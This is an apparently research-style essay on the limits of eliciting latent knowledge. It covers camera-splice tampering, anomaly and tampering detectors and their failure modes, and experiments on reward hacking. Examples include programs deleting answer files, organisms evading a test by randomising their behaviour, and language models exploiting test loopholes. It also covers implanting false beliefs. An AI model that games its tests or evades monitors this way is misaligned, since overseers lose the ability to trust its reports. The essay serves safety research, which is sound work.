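Philosophers of science have tried to work out how evidence should affect the hypothesis that something other than the known theories is true. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Salmon discusses the nineteenth-century dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, needs a list of hypotheses that covers every possibility. Since both theories might have been false, the list needs a third entry, which Abner Shimony named the catch-all hypothesis. To apply the theorem, a scientist has to say how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. Salmon considers this hopeless because the catch-all includes theories that nobody has thought of yet, so estimating that probability would mean guessing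 the future history of science.

Suppose the owner hears a faint hum on the camera line, which a working camera produces on one night in a million. The probability of "something else" rises from 0.1% to 99.9% if it would always cause a hum, but stays at 0.1% if it would cause one just as often as a working camera does. The owner can't tell which probability is right, because the label "something else" doesn't specify how often a hum would occur.

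An undisturbed video is an easier case because such videos are so common on nights without tampering. Seeing one doesn't noticeably raise the owner's general suspicion, however the owner specifies the catch-all.

Salmon avoids the difficulty by comparing only named theories. The term that involves the catch-all cancels in the ratio of two theories' probabilities, so scientists can prefer waves to particles without estimating it. This works for choosing between theories, but it doesn't give the owner the probability that the diamond is there. A video of the diamond strongly favours "the diamond is there" over "a thief took it in full view", but the owner can't decide whether to send the guard from that comparison alone.

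Statisticians have disagreed about whether to assign the catch-all a probability. In an exchange reproduced in *The “catch-all” factor* (2017), Lindley was willing to give unnamed hypotheses some small prior probability. Barnard objected that every other probability would then depend on that arbitrary choice, and that results from different experiments would no longer be comparable. According to a reply to Barnard in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), "something else" is a workable hypothesis for anyone who can honestly call it rather improbable. The owner's 0.1% meets that condition, and records of past thefts make it less arbitrary than Barnard feared.

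In *Vindication*, Shimony warns against giving unspecified doubts too much weight. When investigators disagree about whether a sample has a particular bias, they can run a further check and often come to agree. If suspicion of "possible but unspecified biases" could undermine every check, inquiry would stop. Shimony concedes that deep errors might survive the most strenuous testing, as if a deceiving demon were at work, but thinks it rational to rely on well-tested methods anyway. That is sound advice for a scientist, who would otherwise learn nothing. The owner of a diamond can likewise rely on the camera for most purposes, but still pay $200 for a guard, who can check on the diamond without a theory of what went wrong.

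How strong a general suspicion should be is partly an empirical question. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from history that scientists regularly fail to think of serious alternatives to their theories. Darwin, for example, did not consider that parents and offspring might resemble each other because of a common cause, the genetic material. In a passage quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, Stanford attributes such failures to the limits of human cognitive faculties. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, replies that the risk varies with how the scientific community is organised and how long people have had to find a rival. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, similarly argues that jurors in criminal trials should hesitate to convict if they have good reasons to believe that there are plausible scenarios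 nobody has imagined.

By the same reasoning, a vault that has withstood ten years of paid break-in attempts deserves less suspicion than one that went into use last week. An owner of both might estimate the nightly chance of a faked feed at 0.01% for the old vault and 0.19% for the new one, and send a single guard to the new one. Both estimates would stay the same even on the night a thief spliced the cable.

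## What the limit means for eliciting latent knowledge

On the night of the cable splice, even a perfect reporter would tell the owner that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues would not count this as a failure to elicit latent knowledge. Their problem statement requires the model to run about as fast as it would without a reporter, to predict about as well, and, when asked a question, not to give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. By the ELK report's criteria for knowledge, the predictor doesn't know about the splice, so the answer "the diamond is safe" meets the last requirement even though it is false.

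### Honest answers and true answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer truthful if it gives the actual value of the thing in question, and honest if it gives the value to which the model assigns the highest probability, given its observations.

Their example is a football referee who has to call offside from the reports of linesmen, who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen make a mistake and the referee repeats it, the call is honest but not truthful, and nobody else in that position could have done better. A second referee has linesmen who are never wrong, but believes someone has bribed them, and so ignores a correct report and gets the call wrong. That call is honest too, but this time the referee had all the necessary information and misjudged it.

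Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that honest and truthful answers coincide once a model is capable enough, provided its observations settle the question. Like the first referee's, the predictor's observations on the night of the splice don't settle where the diamond is, so a far more capable predictor with the same inputs would give the same false answer.

### Ignorance as a failure of capability

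Christiano's remedy for predictors that are simply wrong, retraining them on the new data, doesn't help with the splice. But in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's account of mechanistic anomaly detection, Christiano also said such predictors are less worrying because their mistakes don't put careful developers at a disadvantage against someone who just wants power. This second reason does apply to the splice, because a rival who builds the same vault without a reporter has the same predictor, which doesn't represent the splice, and loses the diamond to the same thief.

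A commenter on *Is ELK enough?* defended ELK in a similar way, arguing that an AI can't betray its owner with a fact it doesn't know.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build this defence into a whole design. Their predictor estimates probabilities from a fixed body of data, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. They call such a predictor honest even when it is mistaken, and their safety argument does not cover harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes. They measure safety against the best estimate that the data support, rather than against the truth. They leave open whether the data are good enough to reveal a particular hazard.

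This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but "capability" is a misleading name for what the predictor lacks, because people expect failures of capability to become rarer as models improve. The second referee's kind of mistake should become rarer, but the splice will keep working until the predictor gets information it doesn't have now. Christiano's remedy also assumes that someone discovers the mistake and can still retrain the model.

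### Choosing among a thousand plans

The stronger case for the defence comes from how the planner selects plans. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans. Ten guard the diamond, 40 tamper with the camera in a way that the predictor foresees, and the predictor predicts that the other 950 will end with an empty pedestal on the screen. The planner picks at random from the 50 plans with a good predicted video, so it has an 80% chance of picking tampering, although only 4% of all the plans involve it.

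Now add an outsider who splices the cable on one night in 1,000, whatever the plan. The splice doesn't change the predicted video, so it gives no plan an advantage. By Bayes's theorem,

P(tampering | good video) = P(tampering) × P(good video | tampering) / P(good video).

For the tampering the predictor foresees, this is 0.04 × 1 / 0.05 = 0.8. For the splice, it is 0.001 × 0.05 / 0.05 = 0.001, the same as before the planner chose anything.

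| Kind of tampering | Chance with a plan picked from all 1,000 | Chance with a plan picked for its video | Chance once a perfect reporter has rejected the foreseen tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen by the predictor | 4% | 80% | 0% |
| Splice by an outsider | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A solution to ELK would therefore remove almost all of the risk in this example, but it would have to be very reliable. If the reporter missed just one of the 40 tampering plans, there would be 11 plans left to choose from and a 9% chance of picking that one, which is about 90 times the risk from the splice.

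This contrast grows as the planner searches more plans. If it searches a million plans for the best possible video, it may well choose tampering that the predictor forecasts, because a fake video can show whatever would be rated highest. But the chance of a splice stays at 0.1% however long the planner searches.

Bengio and colleagues make a related argument about training. They consider harms that a predictor could cause only by making many coordinated errors or very large ones. They argue that dangerous predictors, meaning those that would cause such harms, are rare, and that a search is unlikely to find one without a signal of how close it is. They group possible predictors by training loss. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can raise that share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous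 predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

That argument is about predictors that are themselves dangerous. It is less reassuring about outsiders, who need only one wrong answer to steal a diamond. An outsider can also coordinate many wrong answers. If a thief feeds recordings to the monitor every night for a year, the predictor will output "safe" every night, and its wrong answers will be consistent with one another.

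The base rate can also mislead when tampering is a side effect of the plan. Suppose the vault's lock and camera share a circuit that the predictor does not model, and one plan in 1,000 overloads it, which opens the lock and freezes the picture. If plans with good videos overload the circuit no more often than other plans, selecting for good videos again leaves the risk at 0.1%. But plans that seem to guard the diamond may run more motors. If one in ten of them overloads the circuit, the risk rises to 10%, even though the planner wasn't searching for an overload. By the strict definition, this tampering is at least partly represented even without a model of the circuit, because the predicted video correlates with it.

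### A planner that knows more than the predictor

The planner in this example is only a search procedure, so it has no knowledge of its own. Shimi's answer to the commenter on *Is ELK enough?* was about a separate planner with its own knowledge.

The commenter had pictured a different design, in which a large shared network does most of the computation and the predictor, planner and reporter are small parts attached to it. Nearly all of the planner's knowledge would then be in the shared network, where the reporter could read it. Developers could also feed the planner's own activations to the reporter. Shimi accepted that the matrix and child AI cases don't really apply to such a design, and concluded that these cases show how hard ELK is for someone without access to the planner. The ELK report doesn't state that this access is required.

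Another participant asked why a planner that chooses plans based on the reporter's answers would choose one that looks good but is secretly bad. The first commenter answered that the planner has information about how and why it chose the plan, while the predictor receives only the plan. In the same way, plagiarism is easy to commit but hard to detect from the text alone.

Each of them is right about a different kind of planner. A search that ranks plans by their predicted videos and the reporter's answers does not favor the plan that overloads the circuit. A trained planner would choose that plan every time, raising the risk from 0.1% to 100%, but only if it had learned about the circuit from its own experience and also had some use for an open lock.

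The predictor does not represent the overload, but the planner does, so a detector that reads both could find it. The commenter guessed that ARC would, in theory, want overseers to be able to search every computation the planner might have done. In practice, the overseers would get hints about the actual computation from shared weights or from the planner's activations.

Knowledge can also be divided within the predictor. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that contains a smaller learned model and uses it to decide how to do its own calculations, much as a person decides what to work out on paper. Relevant facts might then be in the smaller model or in those calculations, and a reporter for the predictor as a whole might miss them. They wrote that they had "very little idea how hard" ELK would be in such cases.

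### Rewards for what actually happened

Some systems learn from real outcomes instead of predicted ones. They act, receive a score, and become more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Successful tampering raises the score, whether or not any part of the system represents the tampering.

Suppose a developer trains many variants of a vault controller on what the real camera shows. One variant in 1,000 freezes the camera on a good frame, so its picture always looks safe. The others keep the diamond in view half the time. If each round copies variants in proportion to how often their picture looks safe, the ratio of the camera-freezing variant to the others doubles every round. It starts at 1 to 999 and passes 1 to 1 after ten rounds. After 15 rounds, that variant makes up 97% of the population. The low base rate of tampering doesn't protect the developer here, because training now selects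 for the tampering itself.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case involving GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by changing them at random and keeping the versions that do best on a test. In one experiment, the test compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted all the answer files, after which the test gave full marks to every program, including those that were still clearly broken.

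Nothing in these programs connected deleting files with a high score. Someone who read the code of the program that deleted the files could at least have found the instruction that did it. The other programs' perfect scores were just as false, but reading their code would not have shown why, because a different program had deleted the files.

Another case in the collection comes from Charles Ofria, who studied small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Ofria tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The test's inputs were always the same, and the programs evolved to recognise them and stop copying. An internal detector might have found this, because the programs responded differently to the test. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same distribution as the ordinary ones, and the programs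 began to randomise whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test. It followed the same rule in and out of the test, so it contained no representation of being tested.

Language models seem to behave differently, because they come to represent what they are exploiting. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to solve programming problems and rewarded them for passing tests with three known loopholes. One loophole lets a program return an object that compares as equal to anything, including the correct answer. In their main experiment, about 65% of solutions eventually exploited the tests without solving the problem.

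Beigi and colleagues also asked the model at each stage of training to assess a fixed set of such solutions. At step 40, its reasoning treated 82% of them as correct and 11% as wrong. By step 200, the figures were 14% and 74%. Signs that the model could explain how to exploit the tests crossed the researchers' threshold at about step 103. The corresponding pattern in its activations appeared slightly earlier, at about step 96, but frequent cheating began only around step 164.

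The model's activations contained a signal that an internal detector could have read before the cheating became common. Removing the relevant directions from the activations cut the rate of cheating by 26 percentage points while barely affecting ordinary coding accuracy, so the model was using at least part of what the detector would read. The early steps are harder to interpret, because a model that calls a cheat correct may not know that it is a cheat, but direct questions also drew out knowledge of the loopholes that the model's written reasoning had omitted. The experiments covered only coding, with deliberately planted loopholes. A language model that has read a lot about software tests is well placed to recognise such loopholes, whereas a controller that freezes a camera by accident may have no comparable background.

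There is some evidence that training on outcomes makes exploitation more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of two related models on a benchmark that measures cheating with tools. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases, and a variant trained with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The survey treats this difference as suggestive, because such rates depend heavily on the task and the test setup.

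Bengio and colleagues would prevent this kind of selection by keeping the effects of a predictor's answers out of its training. Under their rule, developers cannot reward a predictor for those effects or choose between versions of it by how well things went after deployment. They can include what happened after deployment in the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. Christiano's suggestion to retrain on new data becomes dangerous if developers train several new versions and keep the one whose vault looks safest on camera, because this breaks the rule and selects for tampering again.

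### A thief who can run the predictor

An outsider can do the selecting too. In *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, Wentworth considers a thief who has access to the whole system. The thief runs the reporter first, then takes the diamond if its answer is "safe" and stays at home if it is "stolen", so the answer is wrong either way. Wentworth calls this a diagonalization argument, after a method of proof that constructs a case contradicting every answer on a list.

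Giving a probability instead of a yes or no doesn't solve the problem. Let *p* be the probability of theft that the reporter announces, and let *t*(*p*) be the true probability once the thief has seen the announcement. If the thief steals only when *p* is below 0.5, then *t*(*p*) is 1 when *p* is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so no announcement is accurate, because none satisfies *p* = *t*(*p*). The best the reporter can do is announce 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5. An accurate announcement is possible if the thief reacts more gradually. For example, if the thief steals with probability 1 − *p*, then 0.5 is exactly right.

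Bengio and colleagues treat the same difficulty as a case of predictions that change what they predict. Their predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement. The owner could privately receive two predictions: the thief will come if the system announces "safe", and will stay away if it announces "stolen". Both can be true together. If the system must announce a single probability and none would be accurate, the surrounding software can choose one with the smallest mismatch, or close to the smallest.

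This thief is a problem for ELK's promise as well as for the truth of the answer. If the predictor works out the thief's strategy, it knows that whichever plain answer it gives will turn out false and that the other would have been better. But to work out the strategy, it may have to simulate a thief who is simulating the predictor. It seems more likely that it will fail to foresee the theft and answer "safe", which is wrong but keeps the promise. Wentworth suggests assuming that the thief has no access to the system, but wouldn't accept this assumption for the alignment problem as a whole.

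Access to the predictor also undermines the argument from selection. Suppose there are 100 ways to fake the feed, and the predictor has learned to recognise the preparations for 99 of them. A thief who picks a method at random evades it 1% of the time. A thief with a copy of the predictor can test all 100 methods, find the one it doesn't recognise, and evade it every time. Unlike the planner, this thief has a reason to prefer tampering that the predictor doesn't represent. An owner who builds the vault on a publicly available model lets any thief practise on a copy.

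### Tampering in the trusted set

ARC assumes that the trusted set is free of tampering. If it isn't, it matters a great deal whether the predictor represented the tampering.

In the earlier example with three reasons, the photograph over the lens accounted for 0.01% of the safe-looking forecasts, and the algorithm could ignore reasons that together made up no more than 0.1%. If more photographs get into the trusted set and their share rises to 0.2%, the other two reasons cover only 99.8% of the forecasts, below the required 99.9%. The algorithm then has to count the photograph as a normal reason and stops flagging it.

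Splices in the trusted set have no such effect. The forecasts on the spliced nights come from the normal reason, so the detector learns the same reason it would have learned from a clean set.

The reporter's training follows the same pattern. Suppose it uses 10,000 nights, 10 of which involve tampering, and people label every night by watching the video. The table shows how often each kind of reporter disagrees with the labels.

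| The ten tampered nights | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph that the predictor foresaw, labelled "safe" | 10 | 0 |
| Splice, labelled "safe" | 0 | 0 |
| Splice, with the label later corrected to "stolen" | 10 | 10 |

Only the photographs favour the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this result for what they call an evaluation simulator, a model that gives whatever answer its evaluator believes. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern the model can learn, every sufficiently capable model becomes an evaluation simulator. If the mistakes are unpredictable noise, honesty may still earn the highest reward. Splices that leave no trace are noise to the predictor. They begin to favour the simulator only if the predictor can infer from its evidence that the diamond is gone when the person watching cannot.

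An evaluator that makes no mistakes in training still wouldn't guarantee an honest reporter. Friedl and colleagues also prove that training may then produce the simulator if the evaluator would be wrong outside training and the training method doesn't distinguish between equally capable models.

Christiano and colleagues think there are promising ways to deal with a few bad labels. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, training can still succeed with an error rate well below one in 10,000. Developers could penalise only answers that people consider unambiguously worse than an alternative, or find the few examples that push training towards the simulator and relabel them. They could also train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong. The critic could catch the photograph, because the predictor has computed that it will be there. It could not catch the splice,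 but that label doesn't affect the choice between the two reporters.

Hidden splices lead the owner to underestimate how often splices happen. If 10,000 nights are all labeled "safe", the owner could conclude that tampering is extremely rare, when it happens on one night in 1,000. The owner of the million-dollar diamond might then dismiss a guard who is worth the money.

### Who bears the risk

When the tamperer is the owner's own AI, the risk grows with the strength of the AI's search, and the developers are best placed to reduce it. They choose what the training rewards, and they can give the reporter access to the planner as well as the predictor. ELK addresses this case, and if ELK fails, the owner is harmed by a fault that only the developers could have corrected. This case also includes tampering by the child AI, because the owner's AI would have built it.

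If another party's AI does the tampering, the outcome depends on how capable that AI is relative to the owner's model. Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI as sophisticated as the attacker can reason about what the attacker might do. An owner with a weaker model risks missing the tampering, and a more honest reporter doesn't make up for the difference in ability. Equal ability may not be enough either. If both sides use copies of the same model, the attacker has much of the access that Wentworth assumed it would lack.

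A human outsider has different incentives from a planner. Wentworth points out that a planner has reason to fake only the readings that count towards its score, whereas a thief may want to fool the owner, and so has reason to fake any reading the owner might check. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) considers a landowner who earns carbon credits based on several machine-learning models' estimates of the carbon in the soil. The landowner can alter the site before the measurement, for example by drying the soil, which affects every model's input. A buyer with no connection to the AI may then pay for carbon that isn't in the ground, even if every model's reading was reported honestly.

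## Experiments on models that are wrong while their internals look normal

No published experiment appears to test the cable splice, where an outsider fakes the readings and nothing in the model's input reveals this. If the splice is perfect, any detector that reads only the model must have an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The existing experiments show how well detectors do when the input reveals the tampering, and how much worse they do when a model's wrong answers arise in the same way as its right ones.

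### Tampering that is written into the input

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a label for whether the desired outcome actually happened. In the trusted set, the measurements always match this label. The larger untrusted set includes fake positives, in which every measurement is positive although the desired outcome did not happen. A detector can learn from the texts and measurements in both sets, but it has no access to the labels in the untrusted set.

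One dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. In each program, a vault object starts with a diamond inside, then a protector and a robber each run some code, and three final lines check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. The model reads the program and predicts the results of the three checks. In one fake positive, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the other two checks so that they always pass, and then the robber takes the diamond.

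Roger and colleagues wanted to be sure that the model could represent such tricks. They first checked that it could predict the measurements, because a model that can't may never have learned what the program does. On the vault programs, a model with 350 million parameters predicted individual measurements with an AUROC of 0.97. They also trained models on the true labels to see how well the same network could separate real positives from fake ones, which gave them a ceiling for the other detectors. They wanted datasets in which predicting the measurements requires a model to compute the truth, but they knew of no simple test for this.

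Another dataset consists of programming problems, where the measurements are test results and a fake positive is a wrong program that passes every test. To make fake positives easier to predict, the researchers put the test cases in the prompt, a setup they call very unrealistic. Even so, the AUROC for predicting individual test results was only 0.77, and no detection technique made much progress towards the ceiling.

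The paper's most successful technique relies on botched tampering, such as when an AI hacks one camera but not the other and the two pictures disagree. The technique trains a probe to distinguish examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples, then applies it to examples where all the measurements are good. It did best on a set of stories about an AI with a profit target, some of which describe the AI deceiving its auditor, but it stayed far below a near-perfect ceiling. On the vault programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the ceiling, saying in one place that they almost matched it and in another that they did not come close.

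Roger and colleagues warn that this approach can't handle tampering by anyone other than the AI. The difficulty resembles the one Matolcsi described for deleting parts of a plan. A botched defence against a robber produces conflicting camera readings, just as botched tampering does, so the probe may treat an honest defence as tampering. Roger and colleagues consider outside tampering irrelevant in most of the situations they have in mind. Some of their stories include an outsider who interferes with the measurements, but this outsider tries to make a successful AI look like a failure, and the model can read about the interference in the story.

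In the vault programs, unlike in the splice, the text that the model reads contains everything that affects the diamond, and running the program settles where the diamond is. To turn the dataset into a test of the splice, someone would have to tamper with the computer that runs the programs. For example, if the protector and the robber both do nothing, the diamond would stay in the vault and all three checks would pass on most computers. On one computer in a thousand, an intruder would have altered the Python software so that it deletes the diamond and still passes every check. The model would read the same program and predict the same three passes in both cases, so even a probe trained with true labels could not tell the cases apart.

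*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* also puts the cause of the anomaly in the input. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when the prompt contains a name from one list, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contains a name from another list, such as Bob. The detectors learned what normal processing looks like from easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to pick out the Bob-like prompts among hard questions with names they had not seen. The table gives the detectors' average AUROC and the best AUROC of any single detector, rounded to two decimal places.

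| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
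| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection was good on arithmetic and poor on most of Llama's other tasks. The best results somewhat overstate how well detection would work in practice, because someone who doesn't already know which prompts are anomalous can't tell which detector to choose.

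Llama's low scores have two explanations. On the hemisphere, implication and science questions, Llama hadn't learned to answer the two groups differently in the test. The name was still in the prompt, so its activations may well have contained a trace of it, but any trace didn't affect the answers. On populations and sentiment, Llama did switch to the faulty rule, so its computation changed, yet the average detector still did little better than guessing. The low scores on those two tasks are therefore due to the detectors rather than to the limit on what activations can reveal.

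A detector can score well without detecting faulty reasoning. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every anomalous one used Bob. When more names were added, detection on Mistral improved only on modular addition and got much worse on several tasks, which suggests that the detectors had partly been recognising the names. The detectors also did about as well on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer as on questions where it gives a wrong one. One detector that looked for outliers in Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.841 on the first kind of question and 0.807 on the second.

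Keenan and colleagues' detector checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the losses on trusted examples. They report strong results on images as well as text. On a benchmark of backdoored image classifiers, its effectiveness rating averaged 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. They also have preliminary evidence that it detects images altered to fool the classifier and images unlike anything in the training data. In all these tests, the image itself contains the cause of the anomaly, such as a checkerboard pattern that triggers the backdoor.

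### Wrong answers from ordinary recall

Language models often make mistakes without anyone deceiving them, and some of these mistakes come from the same process as their correct answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training data. A model can use this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but it may also use it to say, wrongly, that Obama was born in Chicago. A model may also say that someone it knows nothing about was born in Portland, with no such association to rely on.

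To separate the two kinds of error, they gave two language models 12,293 factual prompts. They then blocked the flow of information from the name of the person or thing in the prompt to the place in the network where the answer forms, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if it depended on the name more than correct answers do on average, and an unassociated error otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

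Probes on Llama's internal states separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.93, but the AUROCs for associated errors were only 0.58 to 0.69. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer did no better than chance at detecting associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.49. The results for the other model, Mistral, were similar.

The practical difference is larger than it may appear from these numbers. Suppose the probe's scores for correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the owner accepts false alarms on 1% of correct answers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.93 would then catch about 40% of the errors, one with an AUROC of 0.69 would catch about 5%, and random guessing would catch 1%.

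Cheang and colleagues also tried to teach Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that had led to such errors. It declined only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of new questions that had led to them.

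The researchers sorted the errors by how much information flowed from the name, so the similar flow in associated errors and correct answers is unsurprising. But they also disrupted other parts of the computation, including the model's representation of the name and its state just before answering. These parts were important for both associated errors and correct answers, which supports the view that the same process produces both.

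Associated errors are more common for popular subjects, where people are least likely to expect mistakes. They made up about 1% of answers about the least popular subjects, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages, and 14% of answers about the most popular. Another 34% of answers about the most popular subjects were unassociated errors, so nearly three in ten errors about those subjects were associated errors, which probes struggle to detect.

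This is close to what happens on the night of the splice, when the predictor uses its normal process and gets the diamond's location wrong. But it doesn't directly test the theoretical limit, because the prompts that lead to errors differ from those that lead to correct answers. A probe might do better than chance just by learning that models make more errors about birthplaces than about universities. Like noticing the thieves' van, this would help to pick out errors without detecting anything wrong with a particular answer. Llama may also have had the correct birthplace stored somewhere that the probes didn't reach.

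The limit applies exactly when the world changes after training. Suppose a model correctly names the mayor of a town, and the mayor then resigns. Given the same undated prompt the next day, the model will have the same activations and give the same answer. A probe that correctly passed the answer before the resignation will therefore still pass it afterward, when it is false. No experiment is needed to establish this, and a better probe would not change it.

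Other recent tests of error detection give mixed results. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared several methods that look for signs of false statements in a model's internal states. Five were close to chance on every dataset, and only two, DRIFT and SAPLMA, were reliably better. On one benchmark, each averaged an AUROC of about 0.88 across twelve models. The probabilities the models gave to their own words were barely better than chance at detecting errors, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.51 on two datasets, so the internal states contained information about errors that the models' apparent confidence did not reveal.

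An owner can't tell from an average like 0.88 how well the detector will do on associated errors, which come from ordinary recall. If a test consists mostly of questions about obscure people, a probe can get a high score by detecting that the model has nothing to recall. Mixing the two kinds of error in training can also make a probe worse. When Cheang and colleagues added associated errors to a probe's training data, its AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

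Some detectors exclude honest mistakes by design. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes to find "knowing falsehoods", defined as false statements that the model believes to be false. One of its criteria for belief is that the model did well on training data that it could predict well only by treating the statement as true. This is a sensible target for catching an AI that lies, but even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would not flag a truthful reporter's answer on the night of the splice, because the reporter believes that the diamond is on its pedestal.

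### False facts added by training

Researchers can also give a model false beliefs and check whether its activations reveal them. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they generate thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat a false claim as true, and train the model on them.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method on Llama models with false claims of varying plausibility. Some contradict basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others are subtle technical errors or wrong accounts of events covered in the model's original training data. The rest concern events after that training ended, such as the claim that in January 2025 Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The model had learned nothing that contradicted these later claims.

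For their first test, they trained an ordinary truth probe on true and false statements of general knowledge, then gave it pairs of statements, one matching the implanted claim and the other the truth. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false.

The same thing happened when, instead of retraining the model, they put a persuasive version of the false claim in its instructions. A retrained model usually defended the claim in a debate, but a model that had only read it in its instructions often gave it up. A truth probe can therefore report a claim as true even when the model will soon abandon it. An owner who relies on such a probe has to worry about anyone who can write to the model's instructions.

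In a second, harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They then trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. These probes could learn from other implanted falsehoods, and they identified most of the false claims, including those the model had only read in its instructions. The probes missed all the implanted claims about events after the original training, and three of the five about earlier events.

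The probes failed most consistently where the model had no evidence against the false claim. This agrees with the theoretical limit, but only by analogy. Each group had few claims, and the probes were linear, so a more complex detector might have found something. The inputs also differed between claims, so a probe could have succeeded for reasons unrelated to truth.

That seems to have happened to some extent. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and they suspect that the probe used this quirk to recognise implanted claims. They had implanted some true claims as well, to make such shortcuts less useful. When they removed the true claims, the probe became better at spotting false claims about earlier events but still missed all those about later events.

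Retrained models also may not really believe the claims. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns against assuming that they do, because checking what a retrained model believes is about as hard as checking what any other model believes. The model might be playing a role, or hold the belief only in certain contexts. When a probe classifies an implanted claim as true, it could be correctly reading a false belief or failing to detect disbelief. This doubt doesn't arise in the splice case, because the predictor has no information about the theft and so no basis for disbelief.

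### False facts supplied by someone else

A thief who tampers with the camera cable changes the model's input but not the model itself. The closest parallel for a language model is a false statement in its prompt, in a document it retrieves or in the output of a tool. Such a statement is always part of the input, so the model can represent it, but the model may be unable to detect that the statement is false.

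Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, come closest to a controlled comparison. They put false facts inside a special tag in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They then used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into related words, to measure how strongly words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly with a false fact in the tag than with no fact at all.

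They also trained a version of the model on documents about many false facts, placing each document's fact in the tag before it. This taught the model to treat whatever the tag contained as true. They then tested it on facts that were not in its training. On simple questions, the original model acted on such a fact as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt, in 9% of answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. In the trained model's lens readings, words about falsehood appeared no more for a false fact in the tag than for a true one. The difference wasn't due to what the models had written, because both lens readings came from text the trained model had produced.

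The same false sentence therefore left a clear sign in one model and none in the other, because the two models had learned to rely on the source to different degrees. A vault's predictor similarly learns to rely on its camera, because on every trusted night the camera shows what is in the room.

The lens only measures whether certain words come up, so a low reading doesn't prove the model has lost the information. When users challenged the trained model, it gave up its false claims more readily than a model trained on documents about that one fact. Sutradhar and Roger also used relatively small models and expect that more capable ones may be harder to convince.

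Their results for the original model do not necessarily contradict those of Slocum and colleagues, whose truth probe often classified false claims in the instructions as true. Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 highly persuasive prompts for each claim and used the most effective one, while the tag contained a bare statement. The two tools also measure different things. The stricter probes of Slocum and colleagues did classify the claims in the instructions as false, so the activations contained evidence that the ordinary truth probe missed.

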